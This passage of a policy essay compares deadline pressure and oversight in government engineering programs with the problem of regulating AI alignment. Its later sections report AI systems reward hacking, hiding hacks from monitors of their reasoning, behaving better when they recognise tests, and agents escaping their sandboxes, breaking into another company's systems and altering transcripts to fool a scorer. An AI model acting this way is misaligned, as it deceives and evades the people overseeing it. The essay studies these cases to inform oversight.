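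The contamination affected 21 people at a low level, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *DOE releases Investigation of Incident at WIPP by Technical Assessment Team*, and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, judged that the release posed no public health concern. But the repository took in no waste for almost three years, until January 2017. The restart alone cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the department settled with New Mexico for about $74 million, and the Los Angeles Times estimated in 2016 that the total cost could exceed $2 billion. Los Alamos also missed the June 2014 deadline because it had nowhere to send the remaining drums.

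### Fogbank and the missing impurity

At Los Alamos, a specialists' paper contained the right knowledge, but the packers never received it. In the case of Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 warhead carried by Navy submarines, the government had lost the knowledge altogether. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until the end of the 1980s, and the plant was later demolished. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

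*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) no longer knew how to make the warhead material Fogbank, because it had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts that engineers arrived at a tentative method in March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests. That September the NNSA made Fogbank a top priority, under the label "Code Blue", but it took about another year to find a method that worked. The NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, and GAO put the cost of solving the production problems at $69 million.

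Better records would not have been enough to reproduce Fogbank. According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos weapons journal, the old raw material contained an essential impurity that modern equipment removed. The original workers had made good Fogbank for years without knowing that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone before they retired. Their successors discovered the impurity's role by experiment, after following the historical process as closely as they could.

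The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favors reducing nuclear arsenals, objected to treating the delay as proof that the country was running out of weapons experts. It read GAO's findings as evidence of bad management. This view has considerable merit, because the NNSA had recognized the risk early but did not carry out its plan effectively. It had planned to build the new plant in time to practice, make trial batches in a small existing facility, and develop a substitute material in parallel. The Arms Control Association also lists an unrealistic timetable and disagreements over safety procedures among the causes. But the managers' failure would have done much less harm if the plant had still had experienced workers.

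The NNSA later declared the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original", in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency has not checked this with a nuclear test, so the claim depends on laboratory measurements and on engineers knowing which properties to measure.

### HealthCare.gov before the launch

The HealthCare.gov project had plenty of experts, but each understood only part of it. The website was supposed to let people in 36 states buy health insurance starting October 1, 2013. On the first day, 250,000 people were using it at once, five times the number expected. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2016), the watchdog of the US health department, reconstructed the project's history from thousands of documents and interviews with 86 people.

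The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of HealthCare.gov, had separate staff for policy, technology and contracts, and no single project leader with a view of the whole. Policy staff kept changing what the site should do, so programmers had to build it without settled requirements. Thirty of the 45 senior posts in the main policy office were vacant at some point during the five years the inspectors studied, and seven people in turn held one director's job. Newcomers had to learn the project from colleagues who were often temporary themselves.

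One misunderstanding closely resembles the cat litter error. CMS planned a feature called the "anonymous shopper", which would show people insurance plans before they applied. QSSI, the company that built the login system, took the name to mean that visitors could browse without an account, so it expected fewer logins. But visitors would have needed an account to use the feature. CMS then postponed it, and on launch day the login system became the first bottleneck. QSSI said afterward that it had not known every visitor would pass through its system.

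Many of the staff also mistakenly believed that the law required the site to open on October 1, a date the government had chosen itself. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014. The inspectors found that the agency's leaders had no formal discussion of postponing the launch. Some officials wanted to keep the date because they feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law.

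Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about HealthCare.gov. One consulting firm's harsh technical reviews went only to technical staff, and another firm's advice on management went only to senior officials, so neither group saw both. Bad news also became so common that people stopped reacting to it. A month before the launch, leaders asked to see the insurance application working, and the main contractor, CGI Federal, showed them pictures of it. CMS never fully tested all the parts together because some arrived too late.

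CMS told both CGI Federal and QSSI to use a database that few programmers knew. CGI Federal had warned that it lacked the experience, and according to staff at CMS and the database's maker, it never hired enough specialists. It had trouble with the database until the launch. QSSI hired enough specialists and reported no such problems on its part of the system, a hub for checking applicants' details. This suggests that the shortage of expertise did more harm than the database. The comparison is imperfect because CGI Federal had the larger job and its requirements kept changing.

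### Repairing the site

In August 2013 CMS added 60 of its own staff to the 51 already working on HealthCare.gov. Most of the added staff were new to the project and had too little time to learn it, and the launch still failed. In October the government brought in several engineers and managers from leading technology firms. They were also new to the project, but the site improved quickly, from working 42 percent of the time in early November to more than 90 percent by the end of the month.

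The two groups differed in skill, but the later one also had a visible failure to work on. Once the site launched, engineers no longer had to rely on arguments about how bad the code was, because they could watch the site break, change something and see whether it got better. At first they had so little monitoring that they often learned of outages from CNN, and one of their early recommendations was to install proper monitoring. That let them find faults such as a single operation that queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries should have been enough.

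The outsiders worked with the agency's staff and the original contractors, who knew the code and gave them access to it. Together they decided to repair the software instead of starting again. CMS assigned tasks by skill, regardless of who employed the person, and hired QSSI to coordinate all the technical work. Advisers had recommended such a coordinator well before the launch. Policy staff joined the programmers to explain what each page was supposed to do. CMS also bought more computing capacity and postponed features it could not finish. The repaired site could handle about 35,000 people at once, far fewer than had arrived on the first day, and it put any additional visitors in an online waiting room.

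By the end of the first enrollment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. The estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million, and CGI Federal's from $58 million to $207 million. Some project staff told the inspectors that the project's complexity and fixed date would have made it hard for anyone. That is probably true, but the speed of the repair suggests that much of the trouble was avoidable. A program can plan on a late rescue by experts only if its failures are obvious and reversible. The drums at Los Alamos gave little sign of trouble after workers closed them, and nobody could reverse the release.

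### Software with a reason recorded for every change

The programmers who wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software worked for the same agency whose managers misjudged the O-rings, and they made very few mistakes. In *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, an interview with the team, Spector and Gifford wrote that IBM, which built the software, was responsible for supplying it "error-free". In 1996, when the group belonged to Lockheed Martin, the journalist Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* that the last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error apiece, and that the last 11 had 17 in total. He estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have had 5,000.

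Before anyone wrote code, NASA and the programmers agreed on almost every detail in writing, which took about a third of the work. The specification for a satellite navigation upgrade that changed 6,366 lines of code ran to 2,500 pages. Programmers then wrote the code and reviewed it among themselves. A separate team of testers, who reported to a different boss, looked for errors the programmers had missed. Competition with the testers made the programmers check their own work more carefully, and they found about 85 percent of their errors before formal testing began.

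The group also kept two databases. One recorded the history of the code, including when and why each line had changed. The other recorded every error, how it was found, and which earlier checks had missed it. When an error turned up, the group corrected it, then looked for the weakness in its process that had let the error through and searched for other errors that might have entered the same way. Evarts's *Space Shuttle Software*, a short online summary of the article, emphasizes that the group did not look for someone to blame. This made it safer for programmers to report their own mistakes.

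The first database gave the reason for each line of code, whereas the Los Alamos procedure gave no reasons for its instructions. A programmer who wanted to change an old line could look up the reason for it, even if the person who wrote it had left years before. Such a record would not have prevented the Fogbank problem, because nobody knew the reason that needed recording.

The figure of one error in 420,000 lines slightly overstates the group's performance, because each version reused most of the previous one. It is fairer to count errors against only the lines that changed. If a version changed about as many lines as the navigation upgrade, one error would mean roughly 0.16 per thousand new or altered lines, compared with about 12 per thousand lines for commercial software, based on Fishman's figure. On these assumptions, the commercial error rate was still about 75 times the group's.

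Software can also contain errors that nobody has found. Leveson later wrote that the Shuttle software's reputation for perfection was a myth. By her account, NASA had found 16 errors in released versions that could have destroyed a Shuttle. Eight of them had been in software that flew, although the conditions that would have triggered them never arose. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes how the Shuttle ran identical copies of the program on four computers, which compared results every few thousandths of a second. This guarded against a broken computer but not against an error in the program, which all four would have shared. To provide some protection against such errors, a fifth computer carried a backup program that a different company had written. According to the former astronaut Mike Mullane, no crew had to switch to it in 135 missions.

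### What the method needed

The group employed 260 people and cost $35 million a year, or about $83 per line of code. That is expensive for software but not for a government program. Adjusted for inflation, the group's annual cost was about a quarter of the $207 million that CGI Federal's HealthCare.gov contract was eventually worth.

Time and stable requirements would be harder to supply. When Fishman visited, the group had spent more than 20 years on one program for one customer and one kind of spacecraft. The customer knew the technology well enough to say precisely what it wanted. *How to write perfect software* (2015), a blog post quoting the article, points out that the group could set deadlines and meet them under those conditions.

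The early years of the Shuttle software looked more like HealthCare.gov. NASA and its contractors made over 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, and the software cost about $200 million instead of the $20 million first estimated. NASA called off the first launch attempt because the backup computer could not synchronize with the other four. Careful builders had written both systems, and the fault was in the timing between them. The Shuttle flew two days later, once engineers understood the problem.

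The group reached its famous error rate by correcting its process after each mistake, which took years and required mistakes that people could recognize. A new program could copy the separate testers and the record of reasons within months, but it would have no history of errors to learn from.

Success also made the method look unnecessary to people who had not built it. While investigating Challenger, Feynman heard that managers had suggested cutting back the software tests because they were costly and the Shuttle had been flying for years. He opposed the cuts because even a small change to one part of the program could affect another.

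## Statistics on deadlines in public programs

Some agencies make the same kind of decision thousands of times, with more time for some than for others. Researchers have used these agencies' records to estimate how much worse decisions get when time is short. The fatal Challenger launch doesn't allow such a comparison, because NASA made that decision only once and nobody can check what the same managers would have done with more time.

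### Drug approvals before a legal deadline

Before 1992 the FDA had no binding time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for most drugs, later cut to ten, and six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

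Review deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among drugs with a six-month deadline that were still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals had been unusually rare in the sixth month.

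Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had already asked in 2008 whether the rush did any harm. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted later safety problems. The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs. It allowed for the disease each drug treated, the number of earlier drugs for that disease and the company's experience. Both studies reported odds ratios, meaning the odds of a problem in the deadline group divided by the odds in the other group (95 percent confidence intervals in brackets):

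| Later event | 2008 study, as first published | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3–27.8) | 6.9 (1.5–32) |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 (1.2–20.5) | 3.3 (1.2–8.7) |
| Company stopped selling some form of the drug | 3.3 (1.5–7.5) | 1.5 (0.8–2.9) |

The FDA replied in 2008 that the data contained errors, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn or received a black-box warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs. The first version had put the rates at 14 and 3 percent, so the correction lowered the odds ratio from about 5.3 to 3.4. Carpenter admitted to leaving out "four or five" warnings but said that the FDA had missed many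 as well.

The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If the warnings for four of the 13 had been mistakes, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also challenged the later study in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaner data and more controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They were defending their own employer, but the data contain so few safety problems that different analytical choices could plausibly make the result disappear.

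The main weakness in the conclusion is that drugs approved near a deadline may differ from the rest. Applications approved early may have raised few doubts, while those approved late may have needed more evidence from the company. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also compared the deadline group with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and got similar results. They could not compare approvals with rejections because the FDA does not consistently publish data on rejected drugs.

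The researchers suspect that most of the harm from rushing occurs at the end of a review, when the agency settles a drug's label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of having too little time at this stage. If the researchers are right, some of the later warnings came from unfinished labels rather than from drugs that the FDA should have rejected. Patients could still have been harmed before those warnings appeared.

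### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Regulators also hurry when they have no formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15 percent of US drug approvals since 1980 came in December, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In a sample from Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, the share was 21 percent. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia. The FDA's budget year ends in September, so the December peak does not come from an annual quota. Cohen and colleagues think that officials were trying to finish pending work before holidays and the end of the year.

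In the US and Europe, drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of harmful effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months of the same year. The US estimate is consistent with anything from no difference to an increase of about 50 percent. The European estimate is more precise, with a range of roughly 6 to 32 percent.

This comparison is less open than the earlier ones to the objection that the drugs themselves differed. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time risky applications for a December decision. The study's weakness is that it measured harm through reports that doctors, patients and companies file when they suspect a drug. A popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it, but the US results held after adjusting for each drug's market size.

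Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. This estimate is much less reliable than the 20 percent figure, because they count every extra report of a death as a death that a slower review would have prevented, and they leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

US agencies behave similarly when they spend money that expires at the end of the budget year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that federal purchasing in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. NBER's *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014) reports that information technology projects bought in that week were two to six times as likely to have a lower quality rating. The gap reflects more than haste, because an agency with money left over may buy something it had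 already judged not worth having, and that project would probably have rated poorly even if officials had bought it earlier in the year.

### Patent examiners with half the time

The US Patent Office allows each examiner a set number of hours per application, and the number falls with every promotion. For an application in artificial intelligence, a junior examiner at pay grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and a senior examiner at grade 14 gets 23.4 (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*).

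The study covers about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. It compares each examiner before and after promotion, so the result does not depend on senior examiners being more lenient people. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were not choosing easier cases.

When a patent examiner's time per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The average grant rate for all examiners was 68 percent. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application for obviousness, the type of rejection that takes the most work. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), which covered the research,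 reported an estimate that doubling all examiners' time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 points.

Promotion to the highest grades also lets examiners approve patents without a second signature, which might make them more generous. But the grant rate also rose after lower promotions that brought no such power. It jumped at each promotion instead of climbing steadily, and after the jump at grade 14 it fell gradually over the following years. A gradual loss of care with age or experience would not produce that pattern.

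A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean that examiners are making worse decisions. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners usually reach the right answer when they have enough time. They support this with evidence that owners were less likely to renew patents granted after an examiner's promotion, and that later inventors cited those patents less.

The change goes in this direction because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a reason for refusal must grant the patent.

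Cutting staff has much the same effect as cutting hours if the deadlines stay the same. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 posts, more than one in six. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* predicts slower drug reviews and later detection of side effects, but offers no measurements. Serious safety warnings often come years after a drug goes on sale, so anyone deciding on such cuts has to do so long before their full effect on safety can be measured.

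### NASA's fast and cheap missions

In the 1990s NASA replaced some of its large, expensive spacecraft with small ones under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". It flew 16 such missions between 1992 and 2000, and six failed, four of them in 1999.

In May 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs, tried to work out when a mission was too fast and too cheap. He gave each spacecraft a complexity score between 0 and 1, based on features such as its mass, power and instruments, and plotted the score against development time and cost. Failures clustered among missions that had little time or money for their complexity. Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, called this work pioneering but reported that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center's experience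 supported different conclusions. Fryer and Born worked at Goddard, so they had a stake in the answer. But with only a few dozen missions, the pattern may well depend on which ones the analyst includes.

Bearden already knew which missions had failed when he drew the charts, so missions that had not yet flown are a better test. Before NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers launched in 2003, The Space Review compared them with Bearden's data. They fell among failed missions of similar complexity on the schedule chart but among successful ones on the cost chart, and Bearden thought NASA had funded them adequately. Both rovers landed safely and worked for years beyond their planned three months. This suggests that money can partly make up for a tight schedule, although the rovers shared a design and a team, so they amount to only about one test.

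The Aerospace Corporation (2008) later compared ten planetary missions with 56 that orbited the Earth. A planetary mission has to leave when the planets are suitably placed, and for Mars the next chance comes about 26 months later. Its schedule therefore seldom slips:

| | Planetary | Earth-orbiting |
|---|---|---|
| Average schedule growth | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| Full success | 30% | 84% |
| Partial success | 40% | 7% |
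| Catastrophic failure | 30% | 9% |

If the kind of mission made no difference, a gap in success rates this wide would occur by chance about once in 900 times. But planetary missions also travel farther, and some have to land, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a fixed launch date from the difficulty of reaching another planet.

The Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999, shows how a small error can go uncorrected in such a program. The spacecraft fired small thrusters to control its orientation, and each firing slightly changed its path. Software from Lockheed Martin, which built the craft, reported the push in pound-force seconds, but NASA's navigators assumed the figures were in newton-seconds. One pound-force second equals 4.45 newton-seconds, so they underestimated every push by that factor. A lopsided solar panel increased the total error because it made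 the thrusters fire about ten times as often as planned. The orbiter reached Mars at an altitude of about 57 kilometers instead of 226, too low to survive.

An end-to-end test of the software would have exposed the mistake. The navigators had also noticed that their figures did not agree, but they mentioned this informally and never entered it in the problem-tracking system. Their small team was also guiding other spacecraft.

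NASA commissioned a review of its Mars program after losing the orbiter and, ten weeks later, the Polar Lander. *Failure Analysis*, in Dr. Dobb's, summarizes the review's finding that managers had fixed the schedule, cost, scientific goals and launch rocket, all with too little margin, so only risk could vary. A manager who fixes all four in effect accepts whatever risk results, without stating how much.

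Accepting more failures can be sensible if each one costs little and another spacecraft can follow. People still dispute whether the savings are worth it. Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, studied 90 NASA science missions launched between 1994 and 2023. They concluded in 2026 that relying mainly on missions costing under $100 million would not produce high-impact science, as Universe Today reported. Their finding is about small budgets, however, which do not always mean short schedules.

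### Autonomy and monitoring in Nigeria

A government facing a deadline may be tempted to monitor its staff more closely. Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied how management related to results in about 4,700 public projects run by 63 organizations in Nigeria. Independent engineers assessed how much of each project was finished, and a survey recorded how each organization managed its staff.

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2013) reports that organizations with one standard deviation more staff autonomy had completion rates 18 percent higher. Organizations that used incentives and monitoring one standard deviation more had completion rates 14 percent lower.

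These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A ministry whose projects keep stalling may attract more monitoring, while one that delivers may earn more freedom. The 4,700 projects also provide less evidence than 4,700 independent cases would, because management varied among only 63 organizations. Most of the projects were construction work such as roads and buildings, according to Rasul and Rogger's *Managing bureaucrats*. Engineers can inspect such work, so the measure of success is unusually reliable, but few of the projects needed the precision of a submarine hull or a spacecraft.

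The finding is less at odds with the US Navy's heavy auditing of submarines than it seems. The Nigerian survey covered how managers monitored and rewarded people, whereas the Navy's auditors check welds, test records and parts. An agency could leave engineers free to decide how to do the work and still require evidence that the result is sound.

### How large the effects are

The estimates of what time pressure does vary widely, and the largest come from small samples:

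| Comparison | Cases | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and Earth-orbiting missions | 66 missions | Failure or partial success 4.4 times as common |
| Drugs approved near a legal deadline | 314 drugs | Serious safety problems 3 times as common |
| US drugs approved in December | About 3,300 approvals | About 1.2 times as many reports of harm |
| Patent examiners with half the time | 1.4 million applications | Grants 1.1 to 1.3 times as common |

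The rows estimate different quantities, but small studies tend to overestimate effects. With 88 drugs in one group, 226 in the other and a 5 percent rate of problems, an odds ratio has to reach about 2.5 to be statistically significant. If the true ratio were 1.5, a study of this size could get a significant result only by overestimating it. Journals are also less likely to publish nonsignificant results. The patent study largely avoids this problem and has the strongest design, so its moderate effect is the best guide to what happens when trained people do familiar work in half the time.

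Even an exact estimate of how much a deadline changes the odds of failure would not give the chance that a new project fails, because that also depends on the project's chance of failing without the deadline. Suppose a deadline triples the odds. A project with a 5 percent chance of failing without the deadline would then have a 14 percent chance, while one with a 50 percent chance would have a 75 percent chance. The FDA can estimate its starting rate from hundreds of earlier drugs, but nobody has a starting rate for a kind of project that no one has completed.

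It is also unclear whether the odds would change by the same factor. Patent examiners and drug reviewers were using established methods and knew from experience roughly how long a proper review takes. On a project without precedent, extra months may help enormously if the team is close to a solution, or hardly at all if its whole approach is wrong.

The direction of these errors is probably a better guide to other programs than their size. Patent examiners with too little time granted more patents, because refusing one takes more work. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the applicant instead, yet the FDA still rushed to approve drugs before its deadlines. The agency got credit for productivity when it approved drugs and complaints from companies and patients when it rejected them. A law requiring developers to prove an AI model safe would therefore give less protection if the agency applying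 it depended on their fees and had promised them a quick answer.

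## How alignment differs from these engineering problems

Alignment researchers have only part of what the successful programs relied on. Drug reviewers working against a deadline still have trial results to read, and the scientists at Los Alamos could test a bomb in the desert before anyone used one. The successful programs had a specification that everyone accepted, a result that outsiders could check, a fairly mature theory, and failures that they survived and learned from. What they built also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it.

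### Counting bad behavior

There is no agreed definition of an aligned system, but a program can still count one kind of bad behavior. A common choice is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by finding the answer key. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

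Any measured rate of cheating depends heavily on what counts as cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. Its examples include models that copied a solution from memory when they were supposed to work it out. A government could write a limit on cheating into a contract, but it would first have to define cheating and choose the tasks used to measure it. Developers could then train their models to do well on those specific tasks under that definition.

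A mistake at Google shows how badly a measure can mislead once training acts on it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also fell, by accident, on the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

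| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking rose in proportion to hacking itself, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46. An official who counted hacking-related terms would have reported a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

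In a comparable run, Google cut off the training process's access to the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about its hacks. The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

### Systems that recognize a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is in a test, whereas foam breaks a wing panel the same way in a laboratory as in flight. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, discusses an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior in 0 percent of certain tests, an improvement on earlier models. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the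 rate rose to about 8 percent.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the model's internal activity indicated that it thought it was being tested, although it didn't write this.

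Engineers have dealt before with products that detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, and researchers exposed the scheme by measuring exhaust on the road. Developers can likewise catch everyday misbehavior by AI systems by monitoring them in real use. Monitoring would not work for a system that misbehaves only when it has a chance to do something irreversible, because developers would first see the misbehavior when the disaster happened.

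### What an incident can teach

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failure was survivable, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate it. According to Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, as well as the message board the agents had used to communicate.

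The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out that it had missed better ones. METR also could not run the model most involved in the break-in, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either.

After the Columbia accident, investigators could fire foam at a wing panel and see what happened, but investigators at OpenAI could not put the same model back in the same situation. A government could partly address this problem by requiring developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, which would need no new science.

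After the incident, OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it already used on its released models would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had also been running on these agents. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the failure as easy to prevent, but if it is right, part of the remedy was ordinary diligence. That lesson is useful for systems that people can still catch and shut down, but less so for systems that could prevent a shutdown.

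### Tools for reading models

The Manhattan Project's physicists often had to guess, but they had equations that connected what they could measure to what a bomb or reactor would do. When the Hanford reactor stopped, they quickly explained why. Alignment researchers have no comparable equations. The closest they have is interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete explanation of how models work, which has proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more feasible, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be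 a main line of defense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation method uses two copies of the model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a short description in words. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately. A description that left out something important would make the numbers harder to rebuild. But the training doesn't reward a description for being true, so the team used other methods to confirm its findings.

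Goodfire's approach is simpler. Its researchers compared a model's average internal activity on examples of cheating with its average on other examples, and used the difference to find a signal that accompanies reward hacking. They built detectors, called probes, for that signal. The probes caught cases that an AI system reading the model's reasoning missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but anyone with access to the open models could try to repeat it.

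These tools can show that an existing model has a fault. A mature theory would also predict which kinds of training will produce that fault in the next model. DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted by Henry). The team had chosen to concentrate on practical problems a year before Anthropic's announcement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, concluded that the methods still needed conceptual and practical improvements.

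Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the design raised the share to 99 to 100 percent. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, researchers who know what each neuron responds to would still be far from able to predict what billions of connections will do in a new situation.

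### Agencies that can't see their results

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe what results from it. He gave each combination a name:

| | Managers can see the results | Managers cannot see the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production, such as paying retirement benefits | Procedural, such as an army in peacetime |
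| **Managers cannot see the work** | Craft, such as an army at war | Coping, such as a school or diplomatic service |

In peacetime, an army's commanders can watch soldiers drill but can't know how well they would fight. Wilson argued that such agencies come to be run by their procedures, because managers can check whether procedures are followed. In a coping agency, managers can check neither the work nor the results, so they tend to focus on whatever they can count. He also warned that work with measurable results tends to crowd out work whose results can't be measured.

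The uranium plants at Oak Ridge were close to a production agency, since managers could watch the machinery and weigh the output. Bomb design at Los Alamos was closer to a craft agency, since General Groves could not follow the physics but a test would show whether it was right. The Navy's certification of submarines is mostly procedural, because inspectors can trace every weld but will rarely see a hull tested. Certification works as well as it does because metallurgists know which measurements of steel predict cracking.

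An alignment agency could adopt the Navy's habits within months, but it would often not know which measurements to demand. For much of its research, officials who could not follow the work would also be unable to judge the experiments, and would learn whether the conclusions were right only when a more capable system arrived.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that officials would fail at this job. His argument has four premises:

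1. Developers train large networks without a theory of how the resulting systems think.
2. Research that could supply such a theory would also make AI more capable, probably before it made AI safe.
3. Without a theory, officials will hear many competing assurances and be unable to tell which are sound.
4. Even with a theory, someone will eventually have to trust it in a situation that no experiment has reproduced, where the AI really could take power and a mistake would be final.

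He concluded from these premises that governments should stop the development of such systems and look for a different route to the benefits. He thought a pause to give alignment researchers more time would not be enough. The second premise matters mainly for this recommendation, because it implies that the extra research would also bring dangerous systems closer.

Soares described conditions under which officials might cope. Researchers could write by hand small programs that do some of what trained networks do, and could predict a network's strange failures before seeing them. Several teams with this ability would hold competing theories, and officials could follow the scientific consensus. Instead, he expected a crowd of developers, one pointing to good test scores, another to how submissive its model seemed, and another to a scheme for having AI systems watch one another. Perhaps nobody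 would understand enough to proceed, but no applicant would say so. An official who could not say what was missing would find it hard to keep refusing people with money and status. The FDA's habit of approving drugs just before its deadlines suggests this fear is reasonable.

To illustrate the fourth premise, Soares imagined testing a future dictator by first giving him mock power over a town. The townspeople could still remove him, so his good behavior would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Soares also noted that Newton's physics made excellent predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light.

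Recent work on "unlearning" supports the third premise. Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, from a trained model. Afterward the model does badly on questions about the subject, so the method appears to have worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the insides of such models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An official who saw only the test scores might have approved these methods.

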